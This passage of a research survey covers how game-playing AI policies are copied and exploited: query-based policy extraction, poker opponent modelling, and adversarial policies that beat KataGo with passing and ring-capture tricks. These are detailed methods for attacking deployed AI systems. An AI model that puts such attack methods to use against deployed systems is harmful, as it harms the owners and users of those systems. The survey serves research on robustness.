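The copies also made later attacks more effective. In Pong, falsified observations designed on a policy from the target's own family fooled the target more often than those designed on other families. The method takes a lot of computing. Training the classifier requires hundreds of practice policies, although an attacker can reuse the classifier, and the second stage takes about as much computing as training a new policy.

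### Finding out which situations the policy meets

In both attacks, the target acted in its normal environment, so the attacker could see which situations were typical. A rival who can only send queries may not know which situations are typical. If a trading program takes 20 numbers as input, for example, an outsider might not know whether the seventh usually lies between 0 and 1 or between 0 and a million. Most of the outsider's queries would then describe markets that never occur.

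*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Stealthy Imitation, an attack that Zhuang and colleagues developed for this problem in 2024. The attacker guesses the typical range of each input as a bell curve and sends queries drawn from these curves. It trains a copy of the policy by behavioural cloning, then measures where the copy and the original still disagree. A policy tends to be harder to imitate on the inputs it normally receives, so the attacker shifts its guesses towards inputs where the copy is less accurate and repeats the process. Zhuang and colleagues tested the method on policies that control simulated walking and running robots.

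Wu and colleagues conclude that extraction attacks on reinforcement learning policies "remain limited". The experiments above used standard test tasks, and none of them involved copying a strong poker program or a trading algorithm. They show that a policy can be extracted, but not that a rival could copy a complex commercial policy well enough to profit from it.

### Imitating an opponent while training against it

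A rival can train its copy of the opponent and its attack at the same time. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) does this by having the attacker play against the real opponent while an imitator learns from the opponent's side of these matches, again using GAIL. At every step, the imitator predicts the opponent's next action, and the attacker uses this prediction to choose its own. As the attacker improves, it steers the matches into new situations, so more of the imitator's data comes from situations that matter for the attack.

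In early matches, the imitator has little data. Bui and colleagues therefore tried a version that also learns to keep the attacker's reward low, so that it plays slightly better than the real opponent.

They tested their attackers in four contests between simulated bodies, against a fixed opponent that earlier researchers had trained. The table compares the attackers' win rates over 1,000 rounds with those of an ordinary opponent and two earlier attack methods, by Gleave and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues.

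| Contest | Ordinary opponent | Gleave and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | With imitator | With strengthened imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28% | 48% | 80% | 85% | 89% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38% | 56% | 68% | 58% | 67% |
| Sumo Humans | 7% | 22% | 36% | 73% | 72% |
| Sumo Ants | 39% | 10% | 2% | 2% | 3% |

The imitator made a large difference in Sumo Humans, where the attacker learned to stay on its knees and dodge. The gain was modest in Kick and Defend, and there was none in You Shall Not Pass. In Sumo Ants, the opponent can usually force a draw by jumping to the ground without touching the attacker. The trained attackers also settled for draws, and they won far less often than the ordinary opponent.

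Bui and colleagues then hid the opponent's body from the attackers. In Sumo Humans, the earlier attackers' win rates fell to 1% or less, while attackers with an imitator still won 66% to 69% of rounds, apparently because they could rely on its predictions. In the other contests, the best earlier attacker's win rate fell little or not at all, so the test is weaker evidence of the imitator's value there.

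This method needs unlimited practice matches against an opponent that doesn't change. That is realistic for a program the rival can run privately, but much less so for an opponent who plays for money and might notice.

### Recording play

A rival who has only records of past play can start by counting. If an opponent has raised in 50 of the 100 rounds in which it could, the best estimate of its raising frequency is 50%. The standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the truth, is

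√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or 5 percentage points. The true frequency could therefore easily be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so the rival would need 2,500 rounds to reduce it to 1 point.

To estimate how often an opponent raises in a particular situation, a rival needs to see rounds in which that situation came up. If it occurs once in 50 hands, collecting 100 examples takes about 5,000 hands.

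A rival needs far more rounds to detect a small weakness than a large one. After 100 rounds against the rock-paper-scissors policy from the previous section, which plays rock 50% of the time, a rival can be fairly sure that it plays rock too often. If the policy instead mixes rock, paper and scissors 35-33-32, it takes about 3,000 rounds before the 3-percentage-point gap between rock and scissors is twice its standard error. Exploiting that gap then earns the rival only 0.03 points per round on average.

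The poker program built by Caen and colleagues, which relies on counts like these, shows a similar pattern. Against the most reckless opponent, it won 0.82 big blinds per hand more than an equilibrium strategy did with the same cards. Against the three least exploitable opponents, it did worse than the equilibrium strategy, although in one case the difference was within the margin of error. Averaged over 12 opponents, it won 0.11 big blinds per hand more than the equilibrium strategy.

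### When part of the play is hidden

Counting works when the rival can see everything the opponent sees. In poker, the rival can't, because players who fold don't show their cards. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) studies this problem in Kuhn poker, which is played with one King, one Queen and one Jack. Each player puts in $1 and receives one card. A player may bet another $1, and the other player must then call or fold.

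Suppose a rival bets 200 times while holding the King. The opponent calls 40 times, showing a Queen each time, and folds 160 times. The opponent should have held the Queen about 100 times, so it must have folded roughly 60 of them, which puts its calling rate with a Queen close to 40%. Counting only the Queens that the rival saw would give a rate of 100%, because it leaves out the folded hands. In a larger game, many hands could explain the same fold, so the rival needs a more systematic method.

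A common approach is Bayesian Best Response. Before the match, the rival draws up a list of candidate strategies, often chosen at random. After each hand, it updates the probability of each candidate by Bayes' rule. It models the opponent as the average of the candidates, weighted by these probabilities, and plays the best response to that model.

Ganzfried shows that this model may never approach the opponent's actual strategy, even if the opponent never changes it. His proof uses rock-paper-scissors, where nothing is hidden. If an opponent plays rock 80% of the time and no candidate plays it more than half the time, no average of the candidates can reach 80%.

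The method can fail even if an average of the candidates would fit perfectly. In Ganzfried's second example, the opponent plays each move a third of the time, and the candidates are as follows:

| Candidate | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| B | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| C | 20% | 30% | 50% |

Weighting the three equally gives exactly the right answer. However, Bayes' rule assumes that only one of them is true, and A fits the data slightly better than the others. After 300 rounds in which each move comes up 100 times, A is about 600 times as probable as C, and B's probability is negligible. The rival becomes convinced it is facing A and plays scissors every time. It expects to win 0.2 points per round but only breaks even, and its own play is now completely predictable.

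Ganzfried's alternative searches all possible strategies, rather than a list of them, for the one that is most probable given the rival's observations and a neutral starting assumption. When the opponent's card is unknown, the calculation adds up the probabilities of all the cards it could have been. The problem is concave, so a standard search can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best.

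Ganzfried compared the methods in Kuhn poker against 100 randomly generated opponents, playing 3,000 hands against each. A true best response would have won $0.576 per hand, and the best equilibrium strategy $0.173. Ganzfried's method was winning $0.573 per hand by the end, compared with $0.557 for Bayesian Best Response with ten candidates. A model that never converges can therefore still be very profitable, at least against opponents as weak as these.

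For his method to converge, the rival must also keep making moves that reveal new information. A rival who always bets with the King never learns what the opponent would have done after a check. Playing the best response to the current model doesn't guarantee enough variety, so the rival may have to give up some winnings to learn more. Caen and colleagues added this variety in training by having their program act at random 15% of the time while it learned to predict its opponents.

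Nguyen, Seo and Wang (2026), in *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games*, point out that the rival doesn't need to recover the exact policy. Two policies are observationally equivalent if they would look the same to the rival however it played. Since the rival sees its own winnings, any strategy it uses must earn the same on average against two equivalent policies, so failing to tell them apart doesn't reduce the rival's winnings.

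They present two methods. If the rival has a good library of typical playing styles, it can model the player's policy as a blend of those styles instead of assuming that only one of them is correct, which avoids the failure in Ganzfried's second example. Without such a library, the rival can use a faster method, related to Ganzfried's, that considers only the situations that could have come up in the recorded hands.

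Nguyen and colleagues tested both methods in a small poker game and a negotiation game. They scored each model by how much the rival would lose by relying on it, where 0 is as good as knowing the opponent's true policy and 1 is no better than assuming that the opponent picks every action with equal odds. When a blend of the library's styles could reproduce the opponent, the library method scored below 0.01 with one recorded play for each situation the opponent could face. When no blend fitted, it did no better than the equal-odds assumption. The method without a library scored between 0.02 and 0.06 in those cases, but it needed 100 times as many plays.

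Learning during a match was harder. Against opponents that the library couldn't reproduce, the method without a library averaged 0.49 in the poker game. Ganzfried's method averaged 0.54, and the others scored from 1.6 to 3.9, which is worse than assuming nothing. All these results depend on the opponent's policy staying the same.

### What a good copy can miss

A copy can match a policy's average behaviour almost perfectly and still miss the mistakes most valuable to a rival. Suppose a policy blunders in a situation that comes up one time in 10,000. A copy that plays correctly there and matches the original everywhere else agrees with it 99.99% of the time, but is useless for finding the blunder. A rival who recorded 5,000 independent situations, as many as there were steps in Behzadan and Hsu's largest data set, would have a 61% chance of never seeing the one where the policy blunders.

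Chen and colleagues trained CartPole policies to give particular responses in five states that never occur in normal operation, a technique that owners use to identify stolen copies. The extracted copies performed as well as the originals in the normal task but did not reproduce the planted responses. They would presumably also have lacked any accidental flaw that the originals had in those states.

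Even a large record of normal play shows little or nothing about how a policy acts in situations it rarely or never reaches by itself. To learn that, the rival has to query the policy about those situations or steer it into them. The rival also has to test any weakness it finds in a copy of the policy against the real one, because the copy will have flaws of its own.

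## Building a counter-strategy to a game-playing program

A rival who can run a policy, or play against it as often as they like, still has to find a way to beat it. In a small poker game, a computer can calculate the best response exactly. Go and simulated physical contests have too many situations for that, so researchers train a second policy against a frozen copy of the first. If the training works, it produces an adversarial policy, which beats that opponent with legal moves but is often useless against other opponents.

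As the first section explained, a frozen opponent is simply part of the attacker's environment. Suppose the attacker takes action a in situation s, and the frozen policy π replies with action b with probability π(b | s). If T is the game's own rule for how two actions lead to the next situation s′, the attacker faces

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ<sub>b</sub> π(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b)

The attacker doesn't need to know π or T, because it can learn from the results of its games. If the opponent were learning too, π would keep changing, and the attacker's experience from earlier games would become misleading.

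### Simulated robots

Gleave and colleagues tried this on two-player contests in a physics simulator. Their targets were policies that another team had trained through self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Each simulated robot senses the position and movement of its own joints and the position of its opponent's. The researchers trained the attacking policies for only 20 million steps, less than 3% as long. The attackers received a reward only at the end of a round, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw, so training did not favor any particular way of winning.

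In the game You Shall Not Pass, a runner has to reach a finish line and a blocker has to stop it. An ordinary blocker trained through self-play won 47% of rounds. The adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground and lay in a contorted position.

The adversarial blocker might have physically obstructed the runner, or the sight of it might have disrupted the runner's policy. To find out which, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker by replacing its position in the runner's observations with a fixed one, typical of the start of a round. The runner then won 99% of rounds against the same blocker, which rules out physical obstruction. Hiding the opponent isn't a practical remedy, though, because it raised the ordinary blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%.

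Gleave and colleagues also tested an opponent that moved at random and one that didn't move, to check whether any strange behaviour would have the same effect. In You Shall Not Pass, these opponents won less than 1% of rounds, so the adversarial blocker's positions must have had a particular effect on the runner's network. The evidence is weaker in Kick and Defend, a penalty shoot-out, where the random and motionless goalkeepers won 30% to 50% of rounds, presumably because the kicker often missed anyway.

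The attack had limits. In Sumo Humans, a robot that falls over loses, so the attacker couldn't lie down. It learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, and one target fell over in 88% of rounds while trying to tackle it. Against two other targets, the attackers won 62% and 45% of rounds, less often than ordinary opponents did. Four-legged targets, which have fewer joints, were also much harder to exploit. An attacker with fewer joints has fewer ways to influence what its opponent senses.

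The 86% figure comes from the best of five training runs, which may partly explain why Bui and colleagues later got only 56% in the same contest with this method. A rival who needs just one working attack can also use only the best run.

### Training an attacker against KataGo

The robots were not especially capable, and a small change in how a robot moves its legs can make it fall. KataGo was a harder test because it plays much better than any human and chooses from a fixed set of moves. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker as follows:

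1. The attacker's neural network starts with random weights. Gray-box access doesn't allow it to copy KataGo's weights, and a fresh start makes it more likely to explore unusual strategies than to become a slightly better version of KataGo.
2. It plays complete games against a frozen version of KataGo. Training uses only the positions in which it was the attacker's turn, because KataGo's moves would teach it to imitate KataGo.
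3. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations, using KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to a stronger version of KataGo.

At first, the attacker loses almost every game, so wins and losses alone would teach it very little. KataGo's training method, which Wang and colleagues reused, also trains the network to predict details such as which player will own each point on the board, so the attacker learns something even from a lost game. Raising the difficulty gradually helps too. The attacker could start against one of KataGo's early, weak networks. After reaching the latest network, it faced opponents that searched for longer and longer.

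The third step depends on a change to the usual search method, Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. On each visit, the search starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that it hasn't evaluated yet. The network estimates the chance of winning from there, and the search uses that estimate to update its average for every move along the path. On the way down, it chooses the move a with the highest value of approximately

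Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average result of move a so far, P(a) is the probability the network gives it, N is the number of visits to the position, N(a) is the number of those visits that continued with a, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network rates as probable but the search has rarely tried.

In self-play, the search uses this formula and the same network for both players. That makes sense when a program is playing itself, but an attacker that does this assumes its opponent chooses moves the same way it does. Wang and colleagues' search uses the formula only on the attacker's turns. On KataGo's turns, it picks a move at random according to the probabilities from KataGo's network.

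Suppose the attacker is considering a trap that wins 90% of the time if KataGo blunders and 10% of the time if KataGo replies correctly. A safe alternative wins 40% of the time. If the attacker's own network gives the blunder a probability of 5%, the attacker expects the trap to win with probability only 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14, and plays safe. But if KataGo's network gives the blunder a probability of 80%, an attacker that consults that network will calculate 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 and set the trap.

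This version of the search still models KataGo slightly inaccurately, because it assumes that KataGo plays straight from its network without searching. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs KataGo's complete search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree. That version predicts KataGo perfectly, but it multiplies the computing needed by the number of visits KataGo makes per move, or about 4,096 times for a 4,096-visit opponent, so they mostly used the less accurate version.

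### The passing exploit

The first attacker trained for the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor, using 0.13% of the computing that had gone into KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's strongest network of the time when that network played without search. Even without search, the network is about as strong as one of Europe's hundred best players.

The attacker won by getting KataGo to end the game too soon. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the computer rules KataGo was using, the board is then scored exactly as it stands, and an empty area counts for a player only if no opposing stones touch it. The attacker secured one corner and left stray stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. Human players would normally agree that those stones were lost and remove them before counting, but in these games the stones stayed, so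 KataGo's area didn't count. KataGo passed while behind on this count, and the attacker then passed and won.

This exploit is partly a technicality, since it depends on a scoring rule that people seldom apply so literally. It also worked mainly against a KataGo that didn't search. When KataGo made just eight visits per move, the attacker's win rate fell to 15%. The attacker raised it to 88% by modeling KataGo more accurately, simulating its complete search instead of assuming that it didn't search.

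Wang and colleagues then blocked the exploit with a fixed rule. KataGo could pass only if every legal move was inside completely safe territory, so that passing couldn't change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version. The rule weakened KataGo's normal play only slightly. The repaired version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search, and 461 of 1,000 when both made 2,048 visits per move.

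### The cyclic exploit

A rule that blocks one exploit may leave others open. Wang and colleagues repeated the whole attack against the repaired KataGo, starting with an early network that didn't search and ending with the strongest network at 131,072 visits per move. This took 2,223 processor-days, about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo and over 100 times as much as the first attack used.

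The new attacker found a weakness in how KataGo evaluates groups of stones. In Go, a player captures a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large, ring-shaped group and then surrounds it. KataGo doesn't detect the danger in time to save the ring, and losing so many stones at once decides the game.

The table shows how often the attacker won when it made 600 visits per move. The repaired version is the one that cannot pass early.

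| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Repaired | 100% | 1,048 |
| No search | Original | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | Repaired | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 | Original | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | Original | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | Original | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helps it resist the attack, but it still lost most of its games at ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because the last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the gap between them could easily be due to chance.

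Unlike KataGo, the attacker gained nothing from longer searches. It did best with 128 to 600 visits per move, and more visits may have made it slightly worse. Its advantage came from having learned what kind of position to aim for, so it had little need to calculate further ahead than KataGo.

An owner who relied on a program's win estimates to detect an attack like this would usually notice too late. For most of a typical game that it lost, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the attacker captured the ring. In some games, it swung between near-certain victory and near-certain defeat. The attacker's estimates changed much more gradually.

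Wang and colleagues also examined KataGo's network to find the source of the error. They compared positions containing a ring with almost identical ones in which a single stone broke it. The network's internal activity was similar for both until the 26th layer, where a few components responded very differently. This suggests where the problem lies, but it doesn't explain why self-play didn't fix it. The attackers didn't need this information, because they had trained their program using only KataGo's outputs.

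### An attacker that loses to amateurs

A high win rate against KataGo would reveal little about its weaknesses if Wang and colleagues had simply trained a stronger Go program. The same would be true if an attacker won by training a copy of KataGo for longer or giving the copy more time to search.

The attacker's games against people show that it doesn't beat KataGo by being the stronger player overall. KataGo beats human professionals, but the attacker loses to amateurs. When Wang and colleagues put it on KGS, a public Go server, for a month, even novices could win. A program with better general skills than KataGo would have beaten them easily, so the attacker must be exploiting a weakness specific to KataGo. KataGo plays into positions that it mishandles but a novice would handle correctly.

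Such circles appear even at this level once somebody trains a program to beat one opponent, regardless of how it does against anyone else. Some researchers had expected them to disappear, arguing that beginners may beat one another in a rock-paper-scissors pattern, but that in games like Go, players fall more clearly into a single order as they get stronger. That may still be true among programs that are all trying to play well.

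If an attacker beats a policy but loses to players whom the policy beats, the policy's owner has probably found a specific weakness that they can study and repair. If the attacker beats everybody, the policy may just be out of date. Wang and colleagues tracked how much computing their attacker used for a similar reason, since a program that had used far more computing than KataGo might be expected to win even without exploiting a specific weakness.

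### Taking the exploit to other programs

The attacker had learned only from KataGo, and its search predicted KataGo's replies whoever it was playing. It still won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other programs that play better than humans. Those rates are low, but they are notable for an attacker that loses to novices and was constantly predicting the wrong moves.

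Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team, did much better after he studied records of the attacker's games and learned to set up the ring himself, without help from a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS that was unconnected to the team. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would be almost certain to beat anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they made 100,000 visits per move.

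Other people later used the same idea against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. The Chinese company Tencent owns FineArt and has not published it, so a private program can still be exploited if a public one has the same weakness. The programs probably share this weakness because they learned in similar ways, through self-play.

Some weaknesses don't carry over, even between versions of the same program. An attacker that could beat KataGo's latest network also did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not against a much earlier one. Attacks on that early network did poorly against the two later ones. Pelrine had an idea of what he was trying to build, which the attacking program lacked, so he could adjust when an opponent replied differently from KataGo.

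### Approximate best response

At about the same time, Timbers and colleagues developed a very similar method called approximate best response. According to Wang and colleagues, it also trains an attacker with a search that uses the opponent's policy, and gradually increases how much the opponent searches. Timbers and colleagues targeted a private replica of AlphaZero, the program whose training method KataGo adapted.

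The two teams had somewhat different aims. Timbers and colleagues wanted to estimate exploitability in games too large for an exact calculation. Lisý and Bowling's poker attack does this by assuming that nobody will bet again. That hand-written shortcut has no equivalent in Go, but a learned attacker doesn't need one. Wang and colleagues also varied the version of the network and searched for a second exploit after blocking the first, which led them to the ring.

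An attacker's win rate gives a lower bound on its opponent's exploitability. If two players take turns to play Black, neither has an advantage, so the value of the game is a 50% chance of winning. A policy that loses 97.3% of its games to some attacker therefore has an exploitability of at least 47.3 percentage points, out of a possible 50. Timbers and colleagues' attacker won 90% of its games against AlphaZero without search and 65% when AlphaZero made 800 visits per move, which implies exploitabilities of at least 40 and 15 points, respectively.

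These figures don't show that AlphaZero was safer than KataGo. A different attacker might have won more often, and nobody repeated the search for new weaknesses after blocking the first one. The targets also differ in strength. Wang and colleagues estimate that AlphaZero with 800 visits played at least as well as a top-200 professional and possibly better than any human, whereas KataGo with ten million visits is far stronger than human players.

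### People who study a program

Many Go players had been practising with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had used either exploit against it before the team found them. Still, people can sometimes find a program's weaknesses without training an attacker.

In August 2017, a bot built by OpenAI beat the professional player Danil Ishutin, known as Dendi, at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. OpenAI then let visitors to the tournament play the bot, and some of them found ways to win. According to OpenAI, one trick was to lure the bot's computer-controlled soldiers away as soon as they appeared and lead them around the map, which left the bot's tower with too few defenders until it fell. Others bought items that made their character faster at the start and used this advantage to kill the bot's character early.

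These players had no access to the bot's network, so they could only try things and see how it responded. But the bot did not change, and they could share what worked. It had learned through self-play and had presumably never faced an opponent that tried to lead its soldiers away.

OpenAI ran a larger public test in April 2019 with OpenAI Five, which controlled a full team of five characters and had just beaten the world champions. More than 3,000 teams played 7,257 games against it over several days. It lost 42 games to only 29 teams, so some teams beat it more than once. Those teams may have found a weakness they could use repeatedly, or they may have been very good. Its 99.4% win rate against the public is weak evidence of how it would have done against a rival who had trained against it for months. A program can also change while people are studying it. In 2017, poker professionals found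 that Libratus's weak spots were being repaired every night, as a later section describes.

### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, was in an unusually good position to study his opponent, the Go program KataGo. He could run it himself, and *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a match report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, says that he spends more than ten hours a day with Go programs. In July 2026 he played three games against KataGo in Seoul and won 2–1. Several other things helped him, so the result alone does not show that he had learned its policy well enough to beat it.

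The most important was a handicap of two stones, which he placed on the board before KataGo's first move. The Go teacher Nate Morse, interviewed on the game designer Frank Lantz's blog, estimates that this was worth about 18 points. Shin had chosen the handicap himself. He thought the match would not be easy even for him, but he aimed to win all three games. In practice he had never beaten a program with two stones, only with three. Morse says that FineArt wins about 90% of casual games against professionals who have the same handicap.

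The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and was not allowed to calculate during his turns. Players in the casual games against FineArt get only a minute per move, so those results may underestimate what a professional can do with two stones and plenty of time.

Finally, KataGo would have been more dangerous in its special mode for handicap games, which the organisers left off for this match, according to Morse. KataGo's developers trained this mode by having a version that searched more play against one that searched less. In this mode, KataGo makes risky, aggressive moves that a weaker opponent may not be able to answer.

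#### The surprise in game one

Shin had prepared for the first game, planning to keep a lead of about 13 points into the middle of the game and then hold on. KataGo's third move was an unusually distant approach to one of his corner stones. He said afterwards that it took him completely by surprise and that all his preparation was useless within two moves. He thought of asking to restart the game. The shock affected his state of mind, and he never got to play at his own pace.

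Morse adds that Shin misread the move as a sign that KataGo was choosing moves to exploit him, rather than the best ones, and so played too defensively. Later he felt he had to make up for this and became too aggressive. At move 90 he made a small mistake, which KataGo immediately took advantage of. He then had to try to kill a large group of KataGo's stones, failed, and resigned.

The third move remains hard to explain. Morse first thought that KataGo must be in handicap mode, because the move would otherwise be extremely rare. KataGo's search is slightly random, so the move could have been a fluke. People who ran KataGo at home during the match, some with far more search, also found that it sometimes chose different moves. Shin had practised against the same program, but he could not be sure of facing the same policy, and even from an exact copy he would have learned only that this move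 was unlikely.

#### The memorised opening in game two

Shin opened the second game with the "flying knife", a long and complicated sequence that players have studied in detail, so that he could be more certain of KataGo's replies. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) reports that he wanted to fill a large part of the board early, which would leave less space to fight over and give KataGo fewer chances to win back the points it had given away.

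Most opening sequences can't guarantee this, because either player can break off and move elsewhere. Morse says that the flying knife is one of the few in which both players usually have to keep answering. It is also so complicated that a player seeing it for the first time would almost certainly go wrong. When KataGo enters the sequence, it can't take into account that a human opponent may have learned it beforehand. Shin had memorised the correct moves by studying KataGo's play.

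Knowing the program helped Shin in this opening, but it wasn't enough to win the game. He said his opening plan had worked, but the pressure grew so much in the middle of the game that at one point he thought he was losing. KataGo started a fight, and he had to find the right answers himself. He won by 4.5 points.

He won the third game more comfortably, by 11.5 points. Morse describes him as giving up part of his lead to keep the position simple. If a player is 18 points ahead, for example, it can be worth giving up two points to settle a corner where a mistake might lose 20. This works well against an opponent who is better at judging complicated positions, but it doesn't require knowing that opponent's weaknesses.

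#### How much his knowledge of KataGo contributed

In an interview the day after the match, Shin told 김 (2026) that he didn't think he had won, but that he had gained confidence that the gap could be narrowed. The interview appeared in the Korean newspaper Busan Ilbo as *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신”*. He said an even game was still too hard, and humans could barely hold out even at their best. He also said he had seen the match as a wall in front of him, but preparing for it had made him more confident. 이데일리's *"AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026), a Korean news report from the day of the final game, attributes his comeback to playing his own style of Go instead of imitating a computer.

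The scores support his view. He started about 18 points ahead and finished 4.5 and 11.5 points ahead in the two games he won, so KataGo gained roughly 14 points on him in one and 7 in the other. He gave up some of those points in exchange for simpler positions, which makes the figures an inexact measure of the difference in strength. But he almost certainly needed the handicap, at least in the second game. Three games are too few to estimate how often he would win under the same conditions.

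Shin played very good Go, which would also have beaten human professionals, rather than moves that only work against one program. Morse is certain that the ring played no part in the match. KataGo's developers had by then trained the program against that exploit, as a later section explains.

Pelrine won on KGS because he knew of one specific mistake that a KataGo bot would make. He is a much weaker player than Shin, yet he could give the bot a nine-stone handicap and beat it. Shin knew KataGo's general style, its preferred openings and its answers to a memorised sequence, but he still needed a two-stone handicap against it.

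## Acting on knowledge that is partial or out of date

Shin Jin-seo's first game against KataGo showed how quickly preparation can become useless. Someone who relies on a wrong model of an opponent can even do worse than someone with no model.

In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper against the earlier policy that mixes rock, paper and scissors 50-30-20 gains 0.3 points per round on average, but it loses 1 point per round if the opponent switches to scissors. It therefore comes out ahead only if the opponent keeps to the old policy in at least 77% of rounds.

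An opponent can also set this trap deliberately, by feigning a habit and dropping it once the rival has acted on it. While the rival is still watching and playing each move a third of the time, the opponent breaks even whatever it plays, so it can play too much rock without losing points. When the rival switches to paper, the opponent can switch to scissors and win every round until the rival notices. If the opponent first keeps up the pretence for ten more rounds to be convincing, it loses about 3 points, which it can win back with three rounds of scissors.

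The simplest precaution is to toss a coin before each round and play paper on heads and the equilibrium mix on tails. On average, this gains 0.15 points per round if the model is right and loses 0.5 if the opponent switches to scissors. In general, if a best response gains G and could lose up to E, playing it with probability p and an equilibrium strategy otherwise gains pG and risks at most pE. This reduces the gain and the risk in the same proportion. Other ways of hedging offer a better trade-off.

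### How badly a best response can fail

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured the risk in two-player limit Texas hold'em. They typically recorded 5 million hands played by a program, estimated its policy by counting its actions, and calculated a best response to that estimate. They grouped similar hands together to make the game small enough for this calculation. They did this for seven programs, then played each response against all seven and against a program close to equilibrium.

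The response designed for a weak program called A60 won 2,170 millibets per hand against it. (A millibet is a thousandth of the smaller of the game's two bet sizes. A player who folded every hand would lose 750 millibets per hand.) The same response lost between 305 and 701 millibets per hand against each of the other programs. The near-equilibrium program beat A60 by 93, but all six responses designed for other programs lost to A60.

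Even a slight difference between the model and the opponent reduced winnings considerably. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run. The response to S1399 won 75 millibets per hand from S1239, about 30% less than the response designed for S1239 won. A rival who has studied last month's version of a program could expect a similar drop in winnings if the owner has since trained it a little longer.

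### Restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues' remedy starts from a rival who has a model of an old version of a program and guesses that the new version will play 75% of hands in the same way. For the remaining 25%, the rival prepares for the worst. If m is the model and p is the rival's confidence in it, the rival chooses the strategy x that maximises

p · u(x, m) + (1 − p) · min<sub>y</sub> u(x, y)

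The first term is what x wins if the model is right. The second is what x wins against an opponent who knows x and plays the best reply to it. The solution, called a restricted Nash response, is an equilibrium strategy when p is 0 and a best response to the model when p is 1.

For the 50-30-20 policy and a confidence of 75%, the solution is to play paper two-thirds of the time, rock one-third and scissors never. This gains 0.167 points per round if the model is right and risks losing up to 0.333 if it is wrong. The coin toss is worse on both counts, gaining 0.15 and risking 0.5. It plays scissors, the worst move against the model, one round in six. It also plays rock half as often, which leaves the rival less protected against an opponent who switches to scissors.

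Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability wins more against the model than the chosen one. Such a strategy would score higher on the first term and at least as high on the second, so it would have been the maximum instead. The limit on losses holds even if the model is wrong. But p does not set that limit directly, so the rival has to try several values of p and calculate the exploitability of each resulting strategy.

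In their poker experiments, they chose p so that each response was exploitable for about 100 millibets per hand. The table shows average winnings in millibets per hand for four of the seven targets. "Others" means the other six programs and the near-equilibrium program.

| Target | Near-equilibrium program against target | Best response against target | Best response against others | Hedged response against target | Hedged response against others |
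|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | −472 | 582 | 7 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | −318 | 293 | 11 |
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | −167 | 85 | 37 |
| S1239 | 70 | 106 | −11 | 111 | 52 |

Against the two weakest programs, the hedged responses won much less than the best responses but several times as much as the near-equilibrium program did. They also won on average against programs they were not designed for. Against S1239, the hedged response did slightly better than the supposed best response, which was only the best reply to an estimate of S1239's play in the smaller game.

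Johanson and colleagues then built a player that chose among four of these responses during a match, according to how well each was doing. With hedged responses, it won more against two independently developed competition programs than the near-equilibrium program did, but it did poorly against them with best responses.

The exploitability of 100 millibets also applies to the smaller game. Lisý and Bowling's later attacks on no-limit programs show how much an opponent can win by exploiting the way hands are grouped, so the true risk may have been considerably higher.

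### Trusting the model only where there is data

A restricted Nash response uses one level of confidence, p, for the whole model. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, showed that this can fail badly when data is limited. Their opponent was an aggressive program close to equilibrium, from which any counter-strategy could win at most 28 millibets per game. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made the response easier to exploit and less profitable against the real opponent.

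The problem came partly from situations that the rival had never observed, where the model predicted by default that the opponent would call. Observing a million games of the opponent playing itself did not help, because self-play never reached large parts of the game. A crude program that never folded and called or raised at random produced much better data, because it forced the opponent into a wider range of situations.

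Johanson and Bowling's solution, the data-biased response, gives every situation its own level of confidence. If the rival has seen the opponent act n times in situation s, the calculation assumes that the opponent takes action a with probability

c(n) · m(a | s) + (1 − c(n)) · y(a | s)

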